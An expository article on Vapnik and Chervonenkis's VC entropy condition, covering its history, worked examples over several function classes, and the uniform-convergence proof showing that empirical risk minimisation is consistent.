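# Vapnik's VC entropy condition and the consistency of empirical risk minimisation

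## Empirical error, population error and why one law of large numbers is not enough

The VC entropy condition is a criterion in statistical learning theory, which studies when a rule fitted to examples also works on new cases. It concerns the simplest way of fitting a rule, which is to choose, from a class of candidate functions, one that makes the fewest mistakes on the available data. Such a function may still make many mistakes on new data. In the 1960s Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis related this problem to the number of different ways the class can label a random sample. The VC entropy, named after them, is the expected logarithm of that number. Error rates on the sample approach the true error rates for all functions in the class at once exactly when the VC entropy grows more slowly than the sample size.

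Vapnik and Chervonenkis began working together in 1962 at the Institute of Automation and Remote Control in Moscow, part of the Soviet Academy of Sciences and later renamed the Institute of Control Sciences. As Gammerman and Vovk recount in *Alexey Chervonenkis's Bibliography* (2015), they had their first results for infinite classes in July 1966 and submitted a short announcement that year. It reached the probabilist Boris Gnedenko, who told them that their work was not statistics. They resubmitted it on 6 October 1967, changing just the two lines that named the academician who presented it. The resulting three-page paper, *The uniform convergence of frequencies of the appearance of events* (Vapnik and Chervonenkis, 1968), states the entropy condition as the last of its three theorems, with what Bottou, in *In hindsight*, calls a minimal proof sketch. *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative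 Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities* (Vapnik and Chervonenkis, 1971) gives the full proofs. The date of discovery is slightly uncertain. The abstract to the 2015 reprint of the 1971 paper places a draft of its results in July 1966, while the biography of Chervonenkis in *Measures of Complexity* (2015), edited by Vovk, Papadopoulos and Gammerman, dates the entropy criterion to 1966–1967.

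### Risk, empirical risk and a small example

An example is a pair (x, y) of an input x and its correct label y, here 0 or 1. A fixed but unknown probability distribution P generates the examples, and a sample consists of n independent examples. The theory makes no assumption about the form of P. Even for a given input, the label may be random. *Statistical Learning Theory* (von Luxburg and Schölkopf, 2008) illustrates this with the task of guessing a person's sex from height. If 60% of people 1.70 metres tall are men, every rule errs on at least 40% of people of that height.

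The learner has a class F of functions, each of which assigns a label to every possible input. A loss function L puts a cost on each prediction; the 0-1 loss is 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one. The population error of a function f, or its risk, is the expected loss on a new example from P:

R(f) = E L(y, f(x)).

Under 0-1 loss this is simply the probability of a mistake. The empirical error, or empirical risk, is the average loss over the sample:

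Rₙ(f) = (1/n) [L(y₁, f(x₁)) + … + L(yₙ, f(xₙ))].

The learner wants to minimise the population error R(f) but cannot compute it, because the distribution P is unknown. It can compute the empirical error Rₙ(f) by counting errors on the sample. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) therefore uses Rₙ(f) in place of R(f) and chooses from the class a function fₙ with the lowest empirical error. Least squares and maximum likelihood are ERM with other loss functions, so the idea is much older than the theory.

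Suppose the inputs are distributed uniformly over the interval from 0 to 1, and the correct label is 1 from 0.5 upwards and 0 below. The class consists of threshold functions, where the function with threshold t labels every x ≥ t as 1 and the rest as 0. A sample of five inputs is 0.12, 0.31, 0.44, 0.63 and 0.90, with labels 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1. Any threshold above 0.44 and no higher than 0.63 fits the sample perfectly, and ERM may return any of them. If it returns 0.60, the empirical error is 0 but the population error is 0.10, because the function mislabels every input from 0.5 up to 0.6. The best threshold, 0.5, has population error 0.

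### What it means for ERM to be consistent

One would like that shortfall of 0.10 to vanish as the sample grows. Vapnik (1999), in *An Overview of Statistical Learning Theory*, asks for this and for something more. ERM is consistent, for a given class and a given P, if as n grows

R(fₙ) → inf R(f) and Rₙ(fₙ) → inf R(f), both in probability.

Here inf R(f) is the lowest population error in the class, or the value that the errors approach if no function attains it. Convergence in probability means that for any tolerance ε > 0, the probability of missing the limit by more than ε tends to 0. This allows badly misleading samples, provided that they become rare.

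The convergence of R(fₙ) means that ERM eventually chooses functions whose error is close to the lowest the class can achieve. The convergence of Rₙ(fₙ) means that the learner can also estimate that lowest error from the error on the sample. Not every definition of consistency requires both. Vapnik's earlier *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* uses the population error alone, as do von Luxburg and Schölkopf, who add that convergence of the empirical error usually follows as a side result. An example below shows that it does not always follow.

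This definition compares ERM with the best function in the class, which may itself be poor. If every threshold has high error on a problem, consistent ERM over thresholds converges to a high error too. The definition also admits some trivial cases, which Vapnik (1999) excludes with a stricter version in *The Nature of Statistical Learning Theory*.

### A function chosen after the sample

The obvious argument for ERM rests on the law of large numbers, by which the average of independent draws converges to their expected value. Fix a function f before seeing any data. Its losses on the n examples are independent draws with expected value R(f), so Rₙ(f) converges to R(f). For losses between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality puts a number on it:

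P(|Rₙ(f) − R(f)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

For any function in the class fixed before seeing the data, the chance that its empirical error on 1,000 examples is off by 0.05 or more is at most about 1.3%. This bound need not hold for fₙ, even though fₙ is in the class, because fₙ is chosen using those same examples.

The conclusion does not follow, because fₙ depends on the sample. The learner chose fₙ because its losses on these examples were small, so they are not a fair sample of its losses in general. Suppose there are 1,000 worthless rules, each of which labels any example correctly with probability 1/2, independently of the other rules. The chance that a particular rule labels all ten examples in a sample correctly is 1 in 1,024, but the chance that at least one of the thousand does so is about 62%. When that happens, ERM selects a rule with an empirical error of 0.

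Good mathematicians resisted this point. Gammerman and Vovk describe a heated discussion in the summer of 1965 with Yakov Khurgin, a professor who held that a probabilistic statement true of all decision rules must be true of the one the algorithm chose. Chervonenkis replied that the probability of meeting someone with syphilis at random in Moscow might be 1 in 100,000, but that it is much higher in a Moscow venereal clinic, and that looking for the best rule is like going to the clinic. Khurgin then objected that Vapnik and Chervonenkis were demanding *uniform* convergence, and Chervonenkis agreed.

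Vapnik and Chervonenkis already had a bound for finite classes. Suppose the class has m rules. Any rule whose population error exceeds κ gets all n labels right with probability at most (1 − κ)ⁿ, so the probability that at least one such rule does is at most m(1 − κ)ⁿ. The factor m appears because the rule is chosen after seeing the data, and a moderate increase in n is enough to offset it. But for an infinite class, such as the class of thresholds, the bound is infinite. Colleagues suspected that the factor was an artefact of the proof and that better results must hold for a continuum of rules. They were right about some infinite classes, but for others no better proof can remove the problem.

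The simplest such class consists of the finite subsets of the interval from 0 to 1, under the uniform distribution. Every finite set has probability 0. If a set is fixed before sampling, then with probability 1 no sample point ever falls in it, so its relative frequency equals its probability at every sample size, and the law of large numbers holds trivially. But for any sample of n points, the class also contains the set of those n points, which has relative frequency 1 and probability 0. The largest gap between relative frequency and probability over the class is therefore 1, whatever the sample size. For each set separately, the event that the sample hits it has probability 0, but there are uncountably many sets, and together these events cover every possible sample.

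To turn this into a learning problem, let each finite set A define a function with value 1 on A and 0 elsewhere, and let the correct label always be 1. Every function in the class is then wrong with probability 1. ERM picks a set that contains the whole sample, so its empirical error is 0. The population error of the chosen function converges to the best in the class, but only because all the functions have the same population error. The empirical error stays at 0 when it should tend to 1. Vapnik's definition needs its requirement on empirical error because ERM would otherwise count as consistent here, even though the empirical error makes a useless function look perfect.

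Von Luxburg and Schölkopf give an example in which the population error goes wrong too. It uses the distribution and labels on which thresholds did well, but the class now contains all functions on the interval. One function that minimises empirical error stores the labels of the sample points and answers 1 everywhere else. Its empirical error is 0. A new input is almost certainly not one of the sample points, so the function answers 1, which is correct for inputs above 0.5 and wrong for those below. Its population error is therefore 1/2 at every n, no better than guessing.

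### Uniform convergence and the twice-the-gap inequality

What ERM needs, then, is a law of large numbers for the whole class together. Write D for the largest gap between the two errors:

D = sup |Rₙ(f) − R(f)|, over all f in F.

Two-sided uniform convergence holds if, for every ε > 0, the probability that D exceeds ε tends to 0 as n grows. (Vapnik and Chervonenkis assume that D is measurable, so that this probability is defined.) Hoeffding's inequality already gives one sample size at which each function, taken alone, probably has a small gap. But the samples that produce a large gap differ from function to function, and in a large class almost every sample may produce a large gap for some function. Under uniform convergence, a large enough sample probably gives a small gap for all the functions at once. The convergence is called two-sided because D uses the absolute value of the gap, and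 so includes functions that look worse on the sample than they are as well as those that look better.

The 1968 and 1971 papers put this in terms of events. The examples that f labels wrongly form an event with probability R(f) and relative frequency Rₙ(f) in the sample. Bernoulli's theorem, the oldest law of large numbers, covers one event, and the two papers study when it extends to a whole class of events simultaneously. De Lima (2025), in *Topics in Probability, Parametric Estimation and Stochastic Calculus*, still describes controlling the difference between Rₙ(f) and R(f) uniformly over the class as the central problem in selecting a predictor by its empirical risk.

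If D is small, ERM cannot go far wrong. Let g be the best function in the class. Then

R(fₙ) − R(g) = [R(fₙ) − Rₙ(fₙ)] + [Rₙ(fₙ) − Rₙ(g)] + [Rₙ(g) − R(g)]

≤ D + 0 + D = 2D.

The outer brackets are each a gap between the two errors of a single function, so each is at most D. The middle bracket is at most 0 because fₙ has the lowest empirical error in the class. The excess population error of ERM is therefore at most 2D. (If no function attains the lowest population error, take a g that comes as close to it as desired.) The empirical error Rₙ(fₙ) is within D of the best population error, because it is at most Rₙ(g) ≤ R(g) + D and at least R(fₙ) − D ≥ R(g) − D. Uniform convergence is therefore sufficient for both halves of Vapnik's definition of consistency, but this derivation does not show that it is necessary.

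In the threshold example, D is 0.22. The largest gap occurs at the threshold 0.12, which mislabels three of the five sample points, giving an empirical error of 0.60 against a population error of 0.38. The inequality therefore allows an excess error of up to 0.44, while the actual excess was 0.10. The bound is loose because D depends on the function with the largest gap between empirical and population error, even if ERM would never choose that function. This looseness does not matter for consistency, because the excess error tends to 0 whenever D does.

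For thresholds, D tends to 0. Glivenko's theorem states that the fraction of sample points below a converges to the probability of falling below a, uniformly over all a. A threshold at t errs on the interval between t and 0.5, which is the difference of two such half-lines, so the gap between its empirical and population error is at most twice the largest gap in Glivenko's theorem. D stays at 1 for finite sets, although both classes are infinite, so the number of functions in a class cannot explain the difference.

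### Counting losses or counting classifiers

Even an infinite class of functions can label a sample of n points in at most 2ⁿ ways. The pattern count N, which Vapnik and Chervonenkis call the index, is the number of different 0/1 vectors the class produces on the sample. On the five inputs above, the thresholds produce six: 11111, 01111, 00111, 00011, 00001 and 00000.

N could count either the distinct label vectors that the functions assign or the distinct loss vectors that they incur. The convergence of errors concerns losses, but we usually think about classifiers when choosing a class. Under 0-1 loss with two labels, the two counts agree. The loss of f on the i-th example is 1 when f(xᵢ) differs from yᵢ and 0 when they match, so flipping the entries of a label vector where the correct label is 1 gives the loss vector. The same flips apply to every function, and flipping again undoes them,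 so two functions have the same loss vector exactly when they have the same label vector. With correct labels 00011, for example, the six threshold patterns become six distinct loss vectors, 11100, 01100, 00100, 00000, 00010 and 00011. The argument works for any correct labels, including noisy ones, so N and its expected logarithm are the same whether we count classifiers or their losses.

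## What the VC entropy counts and what sublinear growth means

The pattern count N varies with the sample. Six distinct points on a line give the thresholds seven patterns, but if two of the six coincide, those two must share a label and only six patterns remain. Vapnik calls ln N, for the sample actually drawn, the random entropy. The VC entropy is its expected value over samples of n examples from P:

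H(n) = E ln N.

N is at least 1 and at most 2ⁿ, so H(n) lies between 0 and n ln 2 (about 0.693n). H(n) is 0 for a class with a single function and n ln 2 for a class that can label almost every sample in all possible ways. The word "entropy" fits because ln N is the Shannon entropy of a pattern drawn uniformly at random from N patterns. A later proof uses this fact.

H(n) depends on both the class and P. If every input equals 0.3, the thresholds produce two patterns at any sample size, so H(n) stays at ln 2. If P is uniform on the interval, they produce n + 1 patterns, so H(n) = ln(n + 1). Both are sublinear, but for richer classes a change of P can turn sublinear growth into linear growth. The growth function and the VC dimension depend only on the class.

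In 1971 Vapnik and Chervonenkis used logarithms to base 2, so their limit of H(n)/n lies between 0 and 1. Vapnik's later books use natural logarithms, so the largest possible value is ln 2. Multiplying a base-2 value by ln 2 (about 0.693) converts it to natural logarithms, and a limit of zero is zero in either base. Boucheron, Lugosi and Massart (1999), in *A sharp concentration inequality with applications*, use "VC entropy" for the random quantity rather than its expected value.

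### Three classes compared

If P gives no single point positive probability, the n sample points are almost surely distinct. For thresholds, N is then n + 1 for every such sample, so no averaging is necessary.

A half-plane function labels the points on one side of a line 1 and all others 0. Suppose that no three sample points lie on one line, and add a new point to n old ones. An old pattern allows either label for the new point exactly when a line through the new point can produce that pattern, because a slight shift of the line puts the new point on either side. As a line makes a full turn about the new point, it passes each old point twice, so it produces 2n such patterns. Adding the new point therefore raises the pattern count by 2n. One point has two patterns, so n points have n² − n + 2, which textbooks usually write as 2[1 + (n − 1) + C(n − 1, 2)], where C(n − 1, 2) is the number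 of pairs among n − 1 objects.

The finite subsets of the interval, under the uniform distribution, produce all 2ⁿ patterns.

| Class | Patterns on n points | H(n)/n at n = 10 | at n = 100 | at n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds on a line | n + 1 | 0.240 | 0.046 | 0.0069 |
| Half-planes | n² − n + 2 | 0.452 | 0.092 | 0.0138 |
| Finite sets | 2ⁿ | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

The VC entropy condition requires H(n)/n to tend to 0. Growth like ln n, √n or even n/ln n satisfies it, while growth like n/1,000 does not. Thresholds and half-planes satisfy it, since their entropies are close to ln n and 2 ln n respectively.

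No table of this kind can establish the condition by itself, because the condition concerns a limit. For example, the inputs for the finite sets could instead be exactly 0 with probability 99% and uniform on the interval with probability 1%. A sample of 1,000 then contains on average about ten different points from the interval, plus the point 0. The class can label each of these freely, so H(n)/n is about 0.0076, which is lower than the half-planes' value. At n = 10,000 the half-planes' value is 0.0018, but the finite sets' value is still 0.0070, and it never falls below 0.0069, which is 1% of ln 2.

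### All subsets of the whole numbers

Under the uniform distribution, the class of finite sets shatters almost every sample, meaning that it can label the points in every possible way, so it violates the condition. But other classes can shatter arbitrarily large sets, and so have infinite VC dimension, and still satisfy the condition. A class on the whole numbers is one example.

Let the inputs be positive whole numbers and let the class contain every 0/1 function on them, or equivalently every subset. This class shatters any set of distinct numbers, however large. But a sample can contain repeats, and a number that occurs twice must get the same label both times. If K is the number of distinct values in the sample, then N = 2ᴷ and

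H(n) = ln 2 × E K.

E K grows sublinearly for every P on the whole numbers. To see this, choose a cut-off m. At most m distinct values are no larger than m, and there cannot be more distinct values above m than there are draws above m. The expected number of such draws is n P(x > m). So

E K / n ≤ m/n + P(x > m).

For fixed m, the term m/n vanishes as n grows, leaving only P(x > m), which we can make as small as we like by choosing m large enough. Hence H(n)/n tends to 0 for every P.

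Probabilists study K as the occupancy problem, in which balls fall at random into infinitely many boxes and K is the number of boxes with at least one ball. *On the Variance of the Number of Occupied Boxes* notes that K increases without bound when every box has positive probability. H(n) then also increases without bound, but more slowly than n. Its growth rate depends on how fast the probabilities decrease. *Notes on the occupancy problem with infinitely many boxes* (Gnedin, Hansen and Pitman, 2007) surveys the results, including those for power laws.

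Suppose that the number k has probability pₖ proportional to 1/k², which means pₖ = 6/(π²k²). It appears in the sample with probability 1 − (1 − pₖ)ⁿ, and E K is the sum of these probabilities over all k. Approximating the sum by an integral gives

E K ≈ √(6n/π) ≈ 1.38 √n.

Ten thousand draws thus contain about 138 different numbers, and H(n)/n is just under 0.01. H(n)/n falls much more slowly if the distribution has a heavier tail. If pₖ is proportional to 1/k^1.1, the same calculation gives roughly 350,000 different numbers in a million draws. H(n)/n still tends to zero, but at that point it is about 0.24, roughly the value for thresholds at ten examples.

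### Convex sets in the plane

When the data points are whole numbers, the VC entropy grows sublinearly for every distribution P. Each convex set in the plane defines a function that labels the points inside the set 1 and the points outside it 0. For the class of all such functions, whether the VC entropy grows sublinearly depends on P.

If the n sample points lie on a circle, a polygon with any subset of them as its corners contains none of the others. The class can therefore label that subset 1 and the rest 0. This holds for every subset, so all 2ⁿ patterns occur and H(n) = n ln 2.

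When the points are drawn uniformly from a square of area 1, most points of a large sample have others all around them, and a convex set cannot exclude a point surrounded by points it includes. To bound the number of patterns, we can divide the square into m × m equal cells. The boundary of a convex set crosses each grid line at most twice, so it passes through at most about 4m of the m² cells. In every other cell, all the points share one label. Listing the crossed cells and the labels of the points inside them is therefore enough to specify a pattern.

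There are not many possible lists. The boundary moves from a cell to one of its neighbours about 4m times, with a handful of options at each step, which allows at most e^(am) lists for some constant a. For a given list, let B be the number of sample points in the crossed cells. These cells have total area q, at most about 4/m, so B has a binomial distribution and the expected number of ways to label the points in them is at most

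E 2ᴮ = (1 + q)ⁿ ≤ e^(4n/m).

Summing over the lists gives E N ≤ e^(am + 4n/m). With m close to √n, log E N is at most a constant times √n. By Jensen's inequality, H(n) = E log N ≤ log E N, so H(n) grows no faster than √n.

The true rate is lower still. A pattern is determined by the corners of the smallest convex set around the points with label 1, so N is essentially the number of convex polygons whose corners are sample points. (Patterns with at most two corners add 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 to the count.) Bárány, in *Random Points, Convex Bodies, Lattices*, gives the growth of this number for n uniform points in any convex region K of area 1:

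ln E(number of polygons) ≈ 3 · 2^(−2/3) · A(K) · n^(1/3).

Here A(K) is the largest affine perimeter of any convex set inside K, where the affine perimeter is the integral of the cube root of the curvature along the boundary. For the square, A(K) is 4, so the right-hand side is about 7.56 n^(1/3). For a million points this is 756, compared with 693,000 if the points lie on a circle. The formula also covers a disc, so points spread over the disc give growth of at most order n^(1/3), while points on its rim give the fastest growth possible.

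In d dimensions, Bárány's corresponding exponent is (d − 1)/(d + 1), which is 1/2 for d = 3 and 9/11 for d = 10. The growth is therefore sublinear in every dimension but gets closer to linear as d increases.

In both the square and the disc examples, P has a density, so a thin strip around the boundary of a convex set carries little probability. A version of the grid argument works for every density in the plane, but no single rate holds for all of them. For any exponent a below 1, there are densities under which the outermost polygon of the sample has more than nᵃ corners on average for arbitrarily large n, and the class can label all those corners freely. A density also doesn't guarantee that H(n)/n is small at a given sample size. On a very narrow ring, the growth is eventually sublinear, but a moderate sample looks almost exactly like points on a circle, and H(n)/n is still close to ln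 2.

### Why H(n)/n has a limit

In all these examples H(n)/n converges, and it does so for every class and every P because of how pattern counts combine. If we split a sample of n + m points into the first n and the last m, every pattern on the whole sample is a pattern on the first n points followed by a pattern on the last m. The number of patterns on the whole sample is therefore at most the product of the counts on the two parts. It may be much smaller, because some combinations may not occur. For example, the thresholds produce 11 patterns on ten points, but 6 on each half of five points, which gives a product of 36.

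Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The last m points are themselves a sample of size m from P, so taking expected values gives

H(n + m) ≤ H(n) + H(m).

This property is called subadditivity, and it forces H(n)/n to converge. Vapnik and Chervonenkis refer for the argument to a paper by Khinchin on information theory, where the same step shows that a source of symbols has an entropy per symbol. Let c be the greatest lower bound of H(n)/n over all n. For any ε > 0 there is a sample size k with H(k)/k < c + ε. Divide a larger n by k, so that n = qk + r with r smaller than k. Subadditivity gives H(n) ≤ q H(k) + H(r), and H(r) is at most k ln 2. Hence

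c ≤ H(n)/n ≤ H(k)/k + (k ln 2)/n.

As n grows, the last term tends to zero, so H(n)/n eventually lies between c and c + 2ε. Since ε was arbitrary, H(n)/n converges to c. This limit is the entropy rate, and the VC entropy condition is that c = 0.

The proof also shows that c is at most H(n)/n for every n, so the entropy at any one sample size bounds the rate from above. It gives no positive lower bound unless H(n)/n is at its maximum for all n.

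The inequality for pattern counts holds for each sample separately, before any averaging. Steele (1978) used this in *Empirical Discrepancies and Subadditive Processes* to obtain entropy rates as the time constants, or long-run growth per step, of subadditive processes. Steele then used these rates to give necessary and sufficient conditions for the largest gap between frequency and probability to tend to zero almost surely, and derived convergence results for convex sets and other classes.

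### Why H(n)/n never rises

Vapnik states without proof that the VC entropy ratio H(n)/n decreases monotonically, and compares this to the fact that information per observation cannot increase with the number of observations. Subadditivity alone does not imply this. For example, the sequence n/2 rounded up is subadditive, but its ratio to n rises from 1/2 at n = 2 to 2/3 at n = 3. A proof for VC entropy follows from an inequality that Boucheron and colleagues use for a related purpose.

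The inequality is due to Han and concerns Shannon entropy, which measures the uncertainty of a random variable Y with finitely many values:

h(Y) = −Σ P(Y = y) ln P(Y = y).

It is largest when all values are equally likely, and then it equals the logarithm of their number. For random variables Y₁, …, Yₙ, Han's inequality states that

(n − 1) h(Y₁, …, Yₙ) ≤ Σ h(all the variables except Yᵢ),

with the sum running over i from 1 to n. To prove it, write the joint entropy as the entropy of all the variables except Yᵢ, plus the uncertainty about Yᵢ that remains when the others are known. That remaining uncertainty is no larger than the uncertainty about Yᵢ given only Y₁, …, Yᵢ₋₁, because knowing more variables cannot increase it. Now add these relations over all i. The uncertainties of each variable given its predecessors add up to the joint entropy, so n times the joint entropy is at most the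 sum in Han's inequality plus one joint entropy. Subtracting it from both sides finishes the proof.

To apply this to pattern counts, fix a sample and pick one of its N patterns at random, each with probability 1/N. Let Yᵢ be the label that this pattern gives to the i-th point. The joint entropy of the labels is ln N. Without the i-th label, what is left is a random pattern on the other n − 1 points. If Nᵢ is the number of patterns on those points, its entropy is at most ln Nᵢ. Han's inequality then gives

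(n − 1) ln N ≤ ln N₁ + … + ln Nₙ.

For example, with three points and the thresholds, N is 4 and each Nᵢ is 3, so the two sides of the inequality are 2 ln 4 = 2.77 and 3 ln 3 = 3.30. Dropping one point makes two of the four patterns coincide, so the three remaining patterns are not equally likely. The proof therefore bounds their entropy above by ln Nᵢ instead of equating the two.

A sample from P with one point removed is a sample of size n − 1 from P. Taking expected values therefore gives (n − 1) H(n) ≤ n H(n − 1), and so

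H(n)/n ≤ H(n − 1)/(n − 1).

H(n)/n never exceeds ln 2 and never falls below its limit c, so if c = ln 2, it equals ln 2 at every sample size. The class then shatters almost every sample of every size. When c is zero, by contrast, H(n)/n may decline for a very long time before it gets close to zero.

### From the average sample to the typical one

H(n) is an average over samples, and an average can be misleading. An entropy rate of half of ln 2 might in principle mean that the class shatters half of all large samples and produces only a few patterns on the others. Vapnik and Chervonenkis ruled this out in a lemma of their 1971 paper. For every ε > 0,

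P(|(ln N)/n − c| > ε) → 0 as n grows.

So on nearly every large sample, the random entropy per example is close to c, and the number of patterns lies between e^((c − ε)n) and e^((c + ε)n).

The proof of the upper bound uses subadditivity again. We choose a block length k for which H(k)/k is slightly above c, and cut the sample into blocks of k points. The random entropy of the whole sample is at most the sum of the random entropies of the blocks. The blocks are independent and each has expected entropy H(k), so by the law of large numbers, the sum of their entropies divided by n is close to H(k)/k with high probability for large n. Hence (ln N)/n rarely exceeds c by more than ε. If k does not divide n, the few leftover points make no difference in the limit.

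For the lower half, recall that the expected value of (ln N)/n is H(n)/n, which is never below c. Suppose that (ln N)/n fell below c − ε with probability p. Values above c would have to compensate, but the upper half of the proof shows that values noticeably above c are rare, and none exceeds ln 2. For any δ > 0 this gives

pε ≤ δ + ln 2 × P((ln N)/n > c + δ).

The probability on the right tends to 0 as n grows. Since δ can be as small as desired, p must tend to 0 too.

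When c = 0, the conclusion is much easier to prove. The random entropy ln N is never negative, so by Markov's inequality the probability that it exceeds εn is at most H(n)/(εn), which tends to 0. Conversely, if ln N rarely exceeds εn, its average is also small relative to n, because ln N is at most n ln 2 on the samples where it does exceed εn. Vapnik and Chervonenkis therefore give two equivalent forms of their condition, one for the expected entropy and one for the entropy of a typical sample. The 1971 lemma does not give a rate for the concentration, but Boucheron and colleagues later supplied one.

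### How free the next label is

The entropy rate also has a more concrete meaning. Suppose n examples are labelled in a pattern the class can produce, and a new example arrives. Either the class can extend the pattern with both labels, or the earlier labels determine the new one. Vapnik and Chervonenkis split the patterns this way in the proof of a different lemma. If *a* of the patterns determine the new label and *b* leave it open, the number of patterns rises from *a* + *b* to *a* + 2*b*.

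Write φ for the share of patterns that leave the new label open, b/(a + b). The random entropy then increases by ln(1 + φ), and taking expected values gives

H(n + 1) − H(n) = E ln(1 + φ).

φ is 0 if every pattern forces the new label, which leaves the entropy unchanged, and 1 if every pattern leaves the label open, which increases the entropy by ln 2. For thresholds, the n old points divide the line into n + 1 intervals, and only a threshold in the same interval as the new point leaves its label open, so φ is 1/(n + 1). For half-planes, φ is 2n/(n² − n + 2), or about 2/n. For subsets of the whole numbers, φ is 1 if the latest number drawn has not occurred before and 0 if it has, so E φ is the probability of drawing a number that has not occurred before.

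H(n) is the sum of these increases from the first example to the nth, so H(n)/n is their average and the entropy rate is their long-run average. With the finite sets and the mixed distribution, 1% of the examples are new points from the interval. The class can produce every labelling of them, so each adds ln 2 to the entropy. The other 99% are the point 0, which adds nothing after its first occurrence, so the rate is 1% of ln 2.

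The VC entropy condition is in fact equivalent to E φ → 0. For φ between 0 and 1, ln(1 + φ) is at least φ ln 2 and at most φ. If E φ tends to 0, then so do the increases in entropy, and their average H(n)/n does too. For the converse, the monotonicity of H(n)/n implies that the next increase is never larger than the average so far:

H(n + 1) − H(n) ≤ H(n)/n.

If H(n)/n tends to 0, the increases must therefore tend to 0, and so must E φ. The labels of a large sample then leave almost no choice about the next label, on average over the patterns the class can produce. If c is positive, E φ is at least c on average in the long run, so a fixed share of the choice remains however many examples came before.

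## Why sublinear growth makes empirical error converge to population error

If H(n)/n tends to 0, then D, the largest gap between empirical and population error over the class, tends to 0 in probability. The 1971 proof by Vapnik and Chervonenkis reduces an infinite class to a finite number of functions and then applies the argument for a finite class. For m functions fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound (which adds up the m failure probabilities) show that the probability that any of them has a gap of ε or more is at most 2m exp(−2nε²). Under the VC entropy condition, the pattern count N is usually much smaller than any exponential in n, but N cannot simply replace m in this bound because the functions that represent the patterns depend on the sample.

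That substitution is not valid as it stands. The patterns depend on the sample, so they are not fixed in advance. Functions with the same pattern also have the same empirical error but can have different population errors. In the five-point example, all thresholds above 0.44 and up to 0.63 give the pattern 00011, but their population errors range from 0 to 0.13. Picking one function for each pattern could therefore miss the largest gap.

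### A second sample in place of the population error

The proof gets rid of the population error first. Imagine a second sample of n examples from P, independent of the first, and let Rₙ′(f) be the error of f on it. Bousquet, Boucheron and Lugosi, in *Introduction to Statistical Learning Theory*, call it a ghost sample: it exists only in the proof, and the learner never has to collect it. Let D′ be the largest value of |Rₙ(f) − Rₙ′(f)| over the class. Then, once n is at least 2/ε²,

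P(D > ε) ≤ 2 P(D′ > ε/2).

To see why, take a first sample for which D > ε. Some function f in the class then has an empirical error more than ε away from R(f). This f depends on the first sample, but the second sample is independent of the first, so as far as the second sample is concerned f is just a fixed function. Its error Rₙ′(f) has expected value R(f) and variance R(f)(1 − R(f))/n, which is at most 1/(4n). Chebyshev's inequality bounds the probability of a deviation by the variance divided by the square of the deviation, so

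P(|Rₙ′(f) − R(f)| > ε/2) ≤ 1/(nε²) ≤ 1/2.

So with probability at least 1/2, Rₙ′(f) is within ε/2 of R(f), and hence more than ε/2 away from Rₙ(f). The probability that D′ exceeds ε/2 is therefore at least half the probability that D exceeds ε.

A held-out test set works for the same reason. Younes (2025) points out in *Introduction to Machine Learning* that Hoeffding's inequality applies to a function fitted on one sample and tested on another, independent one. Younes also notes that the minimum sample size is almost no restriction, because for smaller n the final bound is typically far above 1 anyway. For ε = 0.1 the minimum is 200 examples.

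This step requires the two samples to be independent of each other and the examples within the second sample to be independent, since otherwise the variance need not shrink like 1/n. It also requires identical distributions, so that the expected value of Rₙ′(f) is R(f), and a bounded loss, which keeps the variance of a single loss at or below 1/4.

### Shuffling the 2n examples

There are now 2n examples, and D′ compares the first half with the second. The examples are drawn independently from P, so reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. The probability that D′ exceeds ε/2 is therefore the expected fraction of the (2n)! orderings for which it does.

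This lets us draw the 2n examples first and hold them fixed. Only the choice of which n go in the first half is then random, and the distribution P doesn't matter until we average over samples again. The shuffle requires only that every ordering of the examples be equally likely. This property, called exchangeability, is weaker than independence.

With the examples fixed, the class produces a fixed number of patterns on them, N₂ₙ. Two functions with the same pattern err on the same examples, so they have the same error in each half however we split the examples. We can therefore pick one function for each pattern and ignore the rest. We pick these functions before making the split, which avoids Khurgin's mistake of treating a chosen function as a fixed one. By the union bound, the share of splits with D′ > ε/2 is at most N₂ₙ times the largest such share for a single pattern. This part of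 the argument uses no probabilistic assumption, only the fact that a 0-1 loss allows finitely many patterns.

What remains is a problem about drawing balls from an urn. Suppose a function errs on m of the 2n examples, and k of these errors land in the first half. Its errors in the two halves are k/n and (m − k)/n, which differ by |2k − m|/n. With ten examples and four errors, for instance, there are 252 ways to choose the first half, and 12 of them put all four errors on the same side. A difference of 0.8 thus has probability 4.8%. For general m and n, Vapnik and Chervonenkis give the bound

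P(|2k − m|/n ≥ ε/2) ≤ 2 exp(−ε²n/8),

but leave out what they call a "simple but long computation". A short derivation uses Hoeffding's inequality, which also holds for draws without replacement. The fraction k/n is the average of n losses drawn from the 2n, and the average of all 2n is m/(2n). The two halves differ by at least ε/2 exactly when k/n is at least ε/4 away from m/(2n), and Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of that by 2 exp(−2n(ε/4)²), which equals the bound above.

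The exponent is 16 times smaller than the 2nε² for a single fixed function. That is the price of comparing two samples instead of comparing one sample with the truth. Putting the steps together gives

P(D > ε) ≤ 4 E N₂ₙ exp(−ε²n/8).

The first theorem on convergence in the 1971 paper replaces N₂ₙ by its largest possible value, which makes the bound independent of P.

### Samples with few patterns and samples with many

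For thresholds under a continuous distribution, N₂ₙ is 2n + 1 on almost every sample, and the exponential decays much faster than this grows. In general, the VC entropy condition does not directly control the last bound. It limits the average of ln N, while the bound contains the average of N itself, which a few samples with very large pattern counts might dominate. Vapnik and Chervonenkis therefore treat such samples separately.

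They set the cut-off at 2^(ε²n/8) patterns. On samples of 2n examples with no more patterns than that, the union bound gives at most

2 · 2^(ε²n/8) · exp(−ε²n/8) = 2 (2/e)^(ε²n/8) ≈ 2 exp(−0.038 ε²n).

The number of patterns adds ln 2 ≈ 0.693 times ε²n/8 to the exponent, and the single-pattern bound subtracts ε²n/8, so about 31% of the subtracted amount remains. Base 2 is convenient, but any base between 1 and e would work.

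On the remaining samples the union bound may be useless, so the proof falls back on the fact that no probability exceeds 1. These samples then contribute at most their own probability, which Markov's inequality bounds:

P(ln N₂ₙ > (ln 2) ε²n/8) ≤ (23/ε²) · H(2n)/(2n).

This is the only place where the proof uses the entropy condition. (The 1971 paper uses its concentration lemma here instead of Markov's inequality.) Adding the two parts and restoring the factor 2 from the second sample gives

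P(D > ε) ≤ 4 exp(−0.038 ε²n) + (46/ε²) · H(2n)/(2n).

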